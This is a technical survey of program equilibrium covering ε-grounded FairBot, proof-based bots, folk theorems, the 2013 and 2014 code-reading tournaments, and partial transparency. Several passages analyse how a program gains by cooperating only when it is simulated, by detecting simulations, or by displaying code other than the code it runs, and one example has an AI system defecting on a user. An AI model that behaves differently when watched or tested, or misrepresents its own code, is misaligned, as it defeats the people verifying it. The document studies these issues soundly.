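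| ε | Average runs in a chain | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

### Programs that the argument leaves out

The derivation uses the same p for simulated and real moves, so it does not cover a program that cooperates in simulations and defects in its real move. ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with such a program, either because of the random draw or because the simulation ended in cooperation. The program earns 4 and ε-grounded FairBot earns 0, however small ε is.

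The model rules this program out by limiting what programs can read. A program's only inputs are the other program's code and some random numbers. A simulated run gets the same kind of inputs as a real one, so a program cooperates equally often in both. This would no longer hold if programs could also, for example, read a clock or check whether another program had started them.

A program can gain by defecting even if it can't reliably tell real moves from simulations. Suppose it defects only when it classifies its move as real, which it does in a share d of real moves and, by mistake, in a share f of simulations. Its average payoff is then 3 + d − 3(1 − ε)f. With ε = 0.1, it gains by defecting if d is more than 2.7 times f. For example, a program that correctly classifies 30% of its real moves and misclassifies 10% of simulations has an average payoff of 3.03.

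The argument also leaves out programs that don't halt. If the opponent runs forever, so does ε-grounded FairBot, unless it cooperates at once. If running forever counts as defection, such an opponent earns 1 + 3ε, the same as DefectBot. If the payoffs are undefined, the equilibrium covers only deviations to programs that halt. Some ordinary programs often fail to halt. For example, a program that always runs its opponent twice, perhaps to check that the answer is consistent, halts against ε-grounded FairBot in only one match out of 81 when ε is 0.1, because each simulation usually starts two more.

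Finally, the opponent's random draws must be independent of the draw that decides whether ε-grounded FairBot simulates it. Suppose ε-grounded FairBot takes its first random number from a public source, and the opponent can read that number both when it actually plays and when it is simulated. The opponent can then defect exactly when ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without simulating it, earning 4 in those cases and 3 in all others, for an average of 3 + ε.

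### Cooperating with CooperateBot

ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn 4. Oesterheld defends this in a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. His argument uses the series of programs that begins with CooperateBot, in which each later member runs its opponent against the previous member and copies the result. A player could pick a member of this series at random, and a CooperateBot would then be one possible pick among many.

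Suppose the player submits CooperateBot with probability 0.1, the next program in the series with probability 0.09, and so on, with each probability 0.9 times the last. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot earns 4 when it meets CooperateBot, 0 against the next program, which copies that defection, and 3 against the rest. Its average is 2.83, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. The programs in the series are deterministic, so this method sustains cooperation even if the admissible programs can't make random choices, as long as the players can choose their programs at random.

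Oesterheld accepts that it is better to defect against CooperateBot when it stands for an inanimate object, or in a tournament with many careless entrants. But a program that uses simulation to detect CooperateBot can mistake its own copy for one. Suppose we change ε-grounded FairBot so that, when it doesn't cooperate at once, it first runs the opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. A copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it sometimes fails this test. Two copies then each cooperate with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is 53% for ε = 0.1 and close to half for any small ε. Running the test twice, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates both times, raises the 53% to about 92%.

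### From repeated games to programs

Oesterheld compares ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulated action to every later round. The same method can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs if the strategies react only to the opponent's last move, and the resulting program is as exploitable as the original strategy.

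This leaves out many familiar strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move, and grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, depends on the whole history. A program for either would have to run more than one simulation, and new simulations could then start faster than old ones end.

### Three or more players

The same problem arises with three players. Suppose each program cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, and those start another 3.24. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine here. Raising ε above one half ensures that the programs finish, but then they usually cooperate without simulating anyone.

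Simulating one other player, picked at random, is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives everyone 1, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the player it simulates. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because one player's defection hurts both of the others.

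In another of their games, it does matter who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8, so defecting gains them 5. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. To deter player 2 from defecting, player 3 has to defect in return and player 1 has to take 3 from player 2. Player 2 then loses 3 from each punishment, or 6 in total, which is more than the 5 gained. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and finds a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of choosing which player to simulate makes cooperation an equilibrium in this game.

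### Programs that choose their time step first

Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.42, 0.77, 0.03, the time step is 2. The program then runs every program, including itself, on the sequence starting at 0.77, where they are at step 1, and again on the sequence starting at 0.03, where they are at step 0. At step 0, they act without simulating any program.

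Every simulation is at an earlier step than the run that started it, so the process ends. The program obtains the full history of play at earlier steps and can identify who defected first. It can follow grim trigger or any other computable strategy for the repeated game.

The number of runs can still be very large. When ε is 0.1, the average step is 9. With three players, a program at that step would need 262,144 runs if it repeated every calculation. Only 27 of the simulations are distinct, so storing and reusing their results avoids nearly all the work. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite for small ε without this storage. With it, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

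### With a shared source of randomness

If all the programs receive the same sequence, they agree on the time step, and the match is equivalent to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Any average payoffs the players could reach with a joint lottery are equilibrium payoffs for some ε, provided every player gets strictly more than at the threat point. The text-comparing programs in Tennenholtz's model can't use joint lotteries, so in this respect the theorem covers more outcomes than his.

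Sharing the sequence doesn't let an opponent exploit the times when a program acts without simulating its opponent. An opponent that defects whenever the first number is below ε also defects in every simulation at step 0. Against programs that copy the opponent's last action, it earns 4 at step 0, 0 at step 1 and 3 at later steps. With ε = 0.1, its average is 2.83.

Programs may have private random numbers as well, and these could hide a deviation. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a thief who chooses one of 20 things to steal at random. The others can prevent the theft only if they know which one, and a simulation with different private numbers would predict the wrong target. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore check whether a simulated program reads its private numbers and, if it does, record a special symbol instead of its action. The other players can treat the symbol as a deviation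 and punish it. No algorithm can determine in general whether the numbers affect the action, so a program that reads a private number and ignores it gets the same symbol, even though it acts exactly like one that never reads it.

Filan objects that the players must agree on the source of randomness and on how to turn it into time steps. Oesterheld replies that programs with different values of ε still halt against each other, although their match no longer corresponds to a repeated game. If the programs use different random sources, the results for shared randomness no longer apply.

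Players without a public source of randomness could each put a random seed in their program and have the programs combine the seeds. But a finite seed produces only finitely many sequences, so there is a highest possible time step. A program could be written to defect at that step, where its move must be real because no simulation starts from a higher one. Cooper and colleagues expect the gain from defecting this way to shrink towards zero as the seeds get longer, but leave the details to future work.

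### Without shared randomness

If each program has only its own sequence, it passes that sequence to the programs it simulates. Its simulations are consistent with one another, but they don't match other players' simulations. Two players may therefore disagree about whether a third deserves punishment.

Cooper and colleagues use a game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show the losses this can cause. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, leaving any cooperators with nothing. At most two defectors can succeed, and lower-numbered pirates have priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do this, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

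With shared randomness, universal cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5. The pirates cooperate until someone deviates, and then they all hire lawyers. A pirate who deviates gains 4 at the step where the deviation starts and loses 1 at each later step.

Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4 and base the decision on a number that stays the same throughout each set of simulations. Pirates 2 and 3 then each detect the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 9 when they do. The rest of the time pirate 1 averages 13, getting 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating. The overall average is 10¾, more than the 10 from always cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

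The disagreement does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishments happen together. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all such games, although without joint lotteries. The theorem covers the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, since 1 + 3q − p has a separate term for each player. It also covers the game in which player 1 needs to know who defected first, where cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

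### Limits on all simulating programs

Other simulating programs can do better than these. In a trust game, player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2, and sending doubles it to 6. Player 2 can then keep all 6 or return 4. Without shared randomness, programs that pick their time steps in the way described can't sustain the outcome where player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns 4, but a less symmetrical pair can. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4. Player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return 4.

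Player 1's program needs the second simulation to deter player 2 from sometimes keeping everything. Suppose player 2 switches to a program that keeps everything with probability g. If player 1's program ran only one simulation, player 2 would average 2 + 2g − 4g², which reaches 2.25 when g is ¼. With two simulations, the average is 2 − 6g² + 4g³, which is never more than the 2 that player 2 gets from always returning the money. Player 1's program can safely run two simulations because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

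To find the limits of simulation, Cooper and colleagues define simulationist programs. These may use another program's code only by running it, and may run it only on the programs in the match or other simulationist programs. Without the restriction on inputs, a program could run its opponent against a program that chooses its action by comparing text. If the opponent copied that action, it would reveal details of its own source code.

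They then prove that no simulationist programs without shared randomness can sustain the payoff of 10 for each pirate. How deep each program's simulations go depends on its random numbers. If a pirate defects only at depth t or more, another pirate can detect this only at depth t + 1 or more. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth t or more. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least ¾. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 or more, so pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of t.

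Programs that compare source code can sustain this payoff. If pirate 1 submits a different text, the other two programs detect the difference with certainty and both hire lawyers, so pirate 1 gets 9. Simulation without shared randomness therefore can't reproduce Tennenholtz's full folk theorem. The proof excludes programs that run forever to punish a deviation they have detected. It is still unknown which payoffs simulationist programs can reach in general.

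### Paying to simulate the other player

All these models let every player read the others' code without losing any payoff. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) let only one player simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff. They assume that a simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, including the result of any random choice, and that the simulated player either can't tell it is being simulated or can't react to it.

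In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and can entrust it to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including Alice's $100,000. Without simulation, Alice refuses and both get nothing. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is a better equilibrium in which the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without simulating. Simulating costs Alice exactly as much as the expected loss it prevents, since a 7% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $7,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

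If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This equilibrium disappears if simulation costs more than $20,000. The equilibrium in which Alice refuses exists at $7,000 too, so making simulation available doesn't ensure that she will trust the AI.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one would then protect the profits with a random four-letter password. If the other can cheaply simulate that choice and steal the money, the first will refuse to start the business. The harm arises because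 the simulation reveals the actual password, whereas one that used fresh random numbers would produce a different password and do no harm.

Their model also requires the simulating player to choose the best response to the action it sees in the simulation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is always to defect, so the player gains nothing by paying to simulate. ε-grounded FairBot gets cooperation only because it copies an opponent's cooperation even though defecting would earn more.

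### Simulating everyone together

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) uses a shared device to make all simulations stop at the same depth. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, each program also reports the probabilities of its actions, which the other programs can read directly. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time could then no longer go undetected because of a lucky draw. However, requiring every program to report its probabilities narrows the admissible class.

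In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the players a device that simulates their whole interaction. The simulated players usually have the same device, so the simulations nest until one gives its players no device. The game is then equivalent to a repeated game and has a similar folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues' programs with shared randomness achieve roughly the same result without a central device.

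The folk theorem also allows equilibria that are worse than those of the original game. The 2024 paper predicts that joint simulation would still usually help, because it would be voluntary and players would use it only if they expected to gain. The paper also stresses that agents should be able to show verifiably that they can't tell simulation from reality. Joint simulation therefore removes the need for players to read each other's code, but they still need assurance that no program cooperates only in simulations.

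### Simulation compared with proof search

Simulation and proof search can both require a lot of computing, but for different reasons. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names long running times as a weakness of ε-grounded FairBot. When two copies with ε = 0.01 play each other, a chain averages 100 runs, and each run adds only another copied action. Against an opponent that doesn't simulate, a single simulation is enough. The computing a proof requires depends on how hard the opponent is to analyse and how good the search method is. When a good method finds a proof that two programs cooperate, they don't have to simulate each other repeatedly.

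Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a program could first check whether its opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot. If so, it could deduce that the chain must end in cooperation and skip the simulations. This saves time by bringing back some of the analysis that simulation was meant to avoid, but the program would only need to recognise a few common patterns and could simulate everything else.

Simulation also works on opponents too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks. But the simulator has to reproduce everything that could affect the opponent's real move, and the opponent must not be able to tell that it is being simulated. A proof about the real move doesn't depend on deceiving the opponent. If a program cooperates only in simulations, no sound proof can show that it cooperates in its real move, so a program that cooperates only when it finds such a proof will defect against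 it.

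## What happens when the different kinds of program meet

Most of the cooperation results so far pair a program with its own copy or with another program of the same kind. But a player who submits FairBot can't know whether the other player's program will also search for proofs or will simulate FairBot instead. Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot still all cooperate with one another and with their own copies, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and one of PrudentBot's two conditions is relaxed slightly. All ten pairings are equilibria that pass the survival test.

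### FairBot against ε-grounded FairBot

Let A be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and B the statement that FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so PA can establish from its code that

□A → B.

ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. If FairBot cooperates, it cooperates in both cases, so PA also proves

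B → A.

Together these give □A → A, the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves A. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

Since ε-grounded FairBot acts at random, A has to mean that it cooperates whatever random numbers it receives. Oesterheld models these numbers as an infinite string of bits. If ε is 1/8, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof in PA then has to cover only two cases, strings that start with three zeros and strings that don't. It doesn't have to show that a chain of simulations ends, because FairBot doesn't simulate anything.

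CIMCIC needs an even simpler proof. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, which is B → A with CIMCIC in place of FairBot. This follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem.

### How strict PrudentBot can be

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least some threshold θ. ε-grounded FairBot meets this condition if θ is at most 1 − ε, and the two programs then cooperate for the same reason as FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot.

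If θ is higher, PrudentBot always defects, so the match goes as it would with DefectBot in PrudentBot's place. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot averages 1.3 and ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.9, whereas each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

A player has to choose θ without knowing the opponent's ε. A threshold of 1/3 works for every ε up to 2/3 and doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. With a low threshold, however, PrudentBot misses some chances to defect safely. Suppose an opponent cooperates with everyone except DefectBot, against which it defects half the time. PrudentBot earns 3 against this opponent if θ is 1/3, and 4 if θ is 0.9.

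### What the theorem leaves out

Oesterheld's theorem assumes that programs can search through proofs of any length. This assumption matters little for the pairs that don't include PrudentBot. For instance, FairBot's match with ε-grounded FairBot has the form that the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires, so the two should also cooperate when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is large enough.

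PrudentBot is harder to adapt to bounded proof search. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. With one shared limit on proof length, whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC or a copy of itself still depends on the bounded consistency problem.

ε-grounded FairBot doesn't seem to raise this difficulty. It copies DefectBot's action instead of searching for a proof, so a short calculation shows how often it defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then supplies the proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot. None of these papers states this result. None of the 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues matched with a bounded PrudentBot simply copies what PrudentBot does against it. Admitting one that does would give PrudentBot a partner without solving the open problem.

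The theorem also leaves out CliqueBot, which defects against all four programs because their code differs from its own. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot defect in return. ε-grounded FairBot also defects, except when it cooperates outright.

### The more common convention wins

Suppose a population contains only DefectBots, FairBots and CliqueBots. FairBot earns 3 against another FairBot and 1 against the other two programs. CliqueBot earns 3 against its own copy and 1 otherwise. If FairBots have a share x of the population and CliqueBots a share y, the average payoffs are

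- 1 + 2x for FairBot,
- 1 + 2y for CliqueBot,
- 1 for DefectBot.

Under replicator dynamics, DefectBots decline relative to both of the others, and FairBots gain on CliqueBots whenever x is greater than y, so the more common of the two takes over. A population that starts with 97% DefectBots, 2% FairBots and 1% CliqueBots ends up all FairBots. If the FairBot and CliqueBot shares are swapped, it ends up all CliqueBots. Everyone eventually earns 3 in either case. If the two shares start exactly equal, they stay equal and the average payoff settles at 2, but with even a slight imbalance the more common type takes over.

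FairBots cooperate with each other however their code is written, so every version counts towards x, while each text of CliqueBot has its own y. Suppose 30% of the population are FairBots in many versions and 60% are CliqueBots, split equally among three texts. FairBot then averages 1.6 and each CliqueBot 1.4. CIMCIC and PrudentBot would also count towards x, at least with unlimited proofs.

ε-grounded FairBot belongs to the same convention, but its occasional unconditional cooperation puts it at a disadvantage when it is rare. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.9 against DefectBot, while DefectBot earns 1.3. In a population of only these two programs, ε-grounded FairBot spreads if its share is above 1/18, or about 5.6%, and dies out if its share is below that. FairBot faces no such threshold.

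### Experiments with libraries of programs

Duclaux and colleagues study larger mixtures by computer. They fix a list of programs, called a library, and determine what every pair does when the proof budget is large. They then compute all the equilibria, including those in which players pick their programs at random. They also simulate 1,000 populations under replicator dynamics, with random starting shares. Their payoffs are 1 lower than the ones used here, so the payoffs below are theirs plus 1. This changes neither the equilibria nor the dynamics.

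The four libraries are nested.

| Library | Programs | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs | CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC | 100% |
| Eight programs | the seven and CUPOD | 100% |
| Ten programs | the eight, CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs | the ten, CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |

TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, and DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot. OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot but cooperates with CooperateBot or with EBot itself. DIMDID is CIMCIC with cooperation and defection swapped.

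In every library, the equilibria form three connected groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 and 0. The last group includes the pair of DefectBots.

In the eight-program library, every fully cooperative equilibrium has both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. They can mix it with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, within limits. If they mix only CooperateBot and DUPOC, DUPOC's probability must be at least 1/3, because DefectBot earns more than 3 once CooperateBot's probability exceeds 2/3. Including TitForTatBot lowers this minimum because it, like DUPOC, defects against DefectBot.

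The dynamics lead to similar mixtures. CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of the 1,000 simulated populations. The other 45 lost CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both, but DUPOC's share never ended below 15%.

The equilibrium in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 doesn't use proof search. Each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6, and averages a payoff of 2.5. EBot exploits CooperateBot, and OBot exploits EBot. No program in the library does better against this mixture.

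Adding PrudentBot to the library would destroy this equilibrium. PrudentBot earns 4 against CooperateBot, 1 against OBot and either 3 or 4 against EBot, depending on the bounded consistency problem, so it averages at least 2.83 against the mixture. If PrudentBot also cooperates with DUPOC, it would earn 3 against DUPOC and 4 against CooperateBot. That would break the fully cooperative equilibria that combine only those two programs, though two DUPOCs would still be in equilibrium.

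### Programs that target one opponent

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC, which it recognises by its code. CupodTrollBot treats CUPOD the same way. Adding both to the eight-program library leaves the fully cooperative equilibria in place but makes them harder to reach.

DefectBot earns 4 against DupocTrollBot, while DUPOC earns only 1. In a few of the simulated populations, this advantage made DUPOC extremely rare, leaving almost only DefectBots and OBots, which all defect against one another. Of the 25 populations that Duclaux and colleagues didn't count as reaching full cooperation, 23 were still at full defection at the end of the longest simulation.

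Those 23 populations were still changing, but too slowly for the simulations to show it. Among defectors, DUPOC's payoff exceeds DefectBot's by only 2x, where x is DUPOC's share of the population. Its share therefore grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), so a very small share takes about 1/(2x) units of time to become a large one. From a share of one in ten billion, this takes about five billion units, and the longest simulations covered one billion. In a real, finite population, a share that small would mean that DUPOC had disappeared.

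With CIMCIC in the library, every simulated population reaches full cooperation again. CIMCIC acts like DUPOC against all the first eight programs, but its code is different, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. A program that targets one opponent's exact code has much less effect when another program can take that opponent's place.

All these figures assume an unfavourable answer to the bounded consistency problem. Duclaux and colleagues repeat the eight-program analysis with the other answer, under which DUPOC cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. They find five groups of equilibria instead of three, and the probability of mutual cooperation in the two new groups is 14/27 and 43/147. Only 95.9% of the simulated populations reach full cooperation, and the remaining 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends.

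So fewer populations reach full cooperation when two more pairs of programs cooperate. A likely reason is that DUPOC now earns 3 instead of 4 against DBot and EBot, while those two earn 3 instead of 0, which reduces DUPOC's early advantage over them.

None of the four libraries contains CliqueBot, ε-grounded FairBot or PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues explain that they didn't use much larger libraries because adding strictly dominated programs, which always do worse than some alternative, leaves the equilibria unchanged. That reason doesn't apply to these three, because CliqueBot and ε-grounded FairBot each earn 3 against their own copies, the most that any program can earn against them, and PrudentBot does better than all eight programs against the mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot.

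Adding CliqueBot would create a separate equilibrium with full cooperation, and populations that start with enough CliqueBots would reach it. So DUPOC survived in every simulated population partly because the simulations included no competing convention.

### The 2013 tournament

In a tournament, the entrants decide which programs meet. In 2013, Alex Mennen invited readers of the online forum LessWrong to submit programs that would receive their opponents' source code. Each person could submit one program, written in the programming language Scheme. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once, and the winner received half a bitcoin.

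Mutual cooperation earned each program 2 points, and mutual defection earned each 1. A program that defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator got 0. Programs had ten seconds to answer. If a program ran out of time or crashed, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. This rule was meant to remove any reason to run forever or to trick an opponent into doing so.

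The top three entries, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) says that the attempts to analyse opponents failed thoroughly.

Luck also affected the ranking. Three entrants submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the original winner came third on average, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

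Code analysis had little success in the new results either. The program with the highest average, 37.1 points, cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against every other program after waiting nine seconds. Opponents that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0 points instead of 1. The second-place program was designed to copy its opponent after an extra check, but it had defected in every match of the original tournament.

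Random programs benefited because a program's simulated move can differ from its real one. One example involves DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from this tournament along with OBot and EBot. The winner's program defects 80% of the time against anyone, so it would defect against DefectBot in 80% of DBot's simulations, and DBot would cooperate with it 80% of the time. The winner's program would average 2.4 points in that match, more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation.

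Many of the more elaborate programs were built to deal with other elaborate programs. One entrant started from a design like PrudentBot's but removed the condition that would have made the program exploit CooperateBots. The entrant expected other programs to punish that exploitation, but the tournament turned out to include three CooperateBots. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a standard Scheme command for running code. The entry that finished last chose its action partly by searching its opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "thread".

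In 2018, Oesterheld tested ε-grounded FairBot in a tournament where programs could read each other's code. How well it does in such a tournament depends heavily on how many entries respond to their opponents. With the 2013 payoffs and ε = 0.1, it averages 1.45 against a program that cooperates at random half the time, while DefectBot averages 2. Against a copy of itself it scores 2, while DefectBot would average 1.2 against ε-grounded FairBot. One match against a copy therefore makes up for about one and a half matches against random programs. Against each CooperateBot, it scores one point less than DefectBot does.

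### The 2014 tournament

A second tournament admitted a different class of programs. According to *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, programs couldn't read their opponents' source code but could run those opponents from any starting history and observe the result. One reader pointed out that this made CliqueBot impossible, and the organiser agreed that "program equilibrium" was a poor name.

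The programs were written in Haskell and played matches of 100 rounds, with five seconds per round. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points per round, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. After all the programs had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest repeated the process until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times with 11 entries.

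CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three reached the final together, cooperated throughout and tied. All three used simulation to check whether an opponent would punish a defection. They generally cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. DefectBot never survived the first stage, and neither did Pip, a program of almost 500 lines that sorted its opponents into many behaviour types.

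A fixed number of rounds normally undermines cooperation. Defecting in the last round is safe because there is no later round for punishment. Both players therefore expect defection in the last round, which makes defecting in the round before it safe too, and so on back to the first. Simulation can prevent this, because a program that simulates its opponent can punish a planned defection before it happens.

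One entrant described a program that defects if either player has ever defected. In round 98, it also simulates how the opponent would play rounds 99 and 100 if both players kept cooperating, and defects at once if the opponent would defect in either round. An opponent that defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points but loses at least 4 in later rounds. One that would first defect in round 99 or 100 faces defection in all of the last three rounds. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in all 100 rounds. Two copies can simulate each other without looping forever, because they run simulations only in round 98 and simulate only later rounds.

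The contrast with 2013 doesn't show that running programs works better than reading them, because the two years also differed in other ways. The 2014 programs could retaliate over many rounds, and only one of the 11 descriptions mentions random moves. A 100-round match also averages out much of the luck that affected a single round in 2013.

### When entrants care about their rank

Both tournaments rewarded programs for finishing ahead of others, so a program's success in them is weak evidence about how it would do if players cared only about their own payoffs. In 2013, the nine-second wait earned the program nothing directly, but its author added it to take a point from opponents that would have defected anyway. In 2014, TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in the third-last round. According to CheeseBot's author, TatForTit lost 2 points as a result and CheeseBot lost 5, which made defecting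 a bad move in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a good one in an elimination tournament. TatForTit won 32 of the 1,000 runs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses this problem of how to reward entrants.

In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan recalls that many entrants in a later open-source tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold agreed on a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Their programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained it. This lets programs cooperate even if the rest of their code differs, which CliqueBot can't do. Filan doubts that the strategy makes sense on close inspection, but thinks that simple text checks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation. The check doesn't protect against a program that includes the text and always defects.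 With the payoffs used in the rest of the analysis, such a program earns 4 against any program that relies on the text alone, so two programs that rely on the text alone are in equilibrium only if the rules exclude the defecting program.

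## Programs that see only part of their opponent

Most results so far assume that a program reads the exact code its opponent will run. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. A player might instead query the other program without seeing its code, or might know only who wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with a transparency map, which assigns a belief to each program the opponent might submit. The belief is a probability distribution over the admissible programs, and the player's program receives it as input instead of the code.

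If the transparency map always gives probability 1 to the program submitted, the result is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, no program can react to its opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium under every transparency map, because they ignore their input. Whether cooperation can also be an equilibrium depends on the belief the opponent's program receives when a player switches to defection.

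### Deviations that the opponent can't detect

Write τ₂(p₁) for the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits p₁. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program p₁, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive and every action x, there is an admissible program q such that

- τ₂(q) = τ₂(p₁), so player 2's program receives the same input as before, and
- q plays x on input μ.

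Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the base game's pure Nash equilibria.

To see why, take an equilibrium (p₁, p₂) in which the programs play a₁ and a₂, and let x be a best reply to a₂ for player 1. Player 1 could switch to a program q that plays x and looks the same as p₁ to p₂. Since p₂ would receive the same input, it would still play a₂, and player 1 would get the highest payoff available against a₂. In equilibrium this switch can't be profitable, so a₁ must already be a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any pure Nash equilibrium, the constant programs that play its actions are in equilibrium under every transparency map.

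In any pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect if even one of them can deviate without being detected. That player must defect, and the other then does best to defect too.

Suppose player 2's program can't read player 1's program but sees how it acts against CooperateBot and DefectBot. Player 2 submits a program that cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Player 1 can submit a program that passes both tests and defects against every other program, which earns player 1 4 while player 2 gets 0. Adding more tests doesn't help if player 1's program can still distinguish the real match from all of them. FairBot avoids this problem by looking for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot itself.

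### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

A player might also display one program and run another. We can treat each submission as a pair, a displayed text and a program that runs, and let the opponent's program read only the text. Any text can go with any program, so each player can change the program they run without the opponent's program detecting it, and mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome. Two CliqueBots or two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium only if players have to run the code they display.

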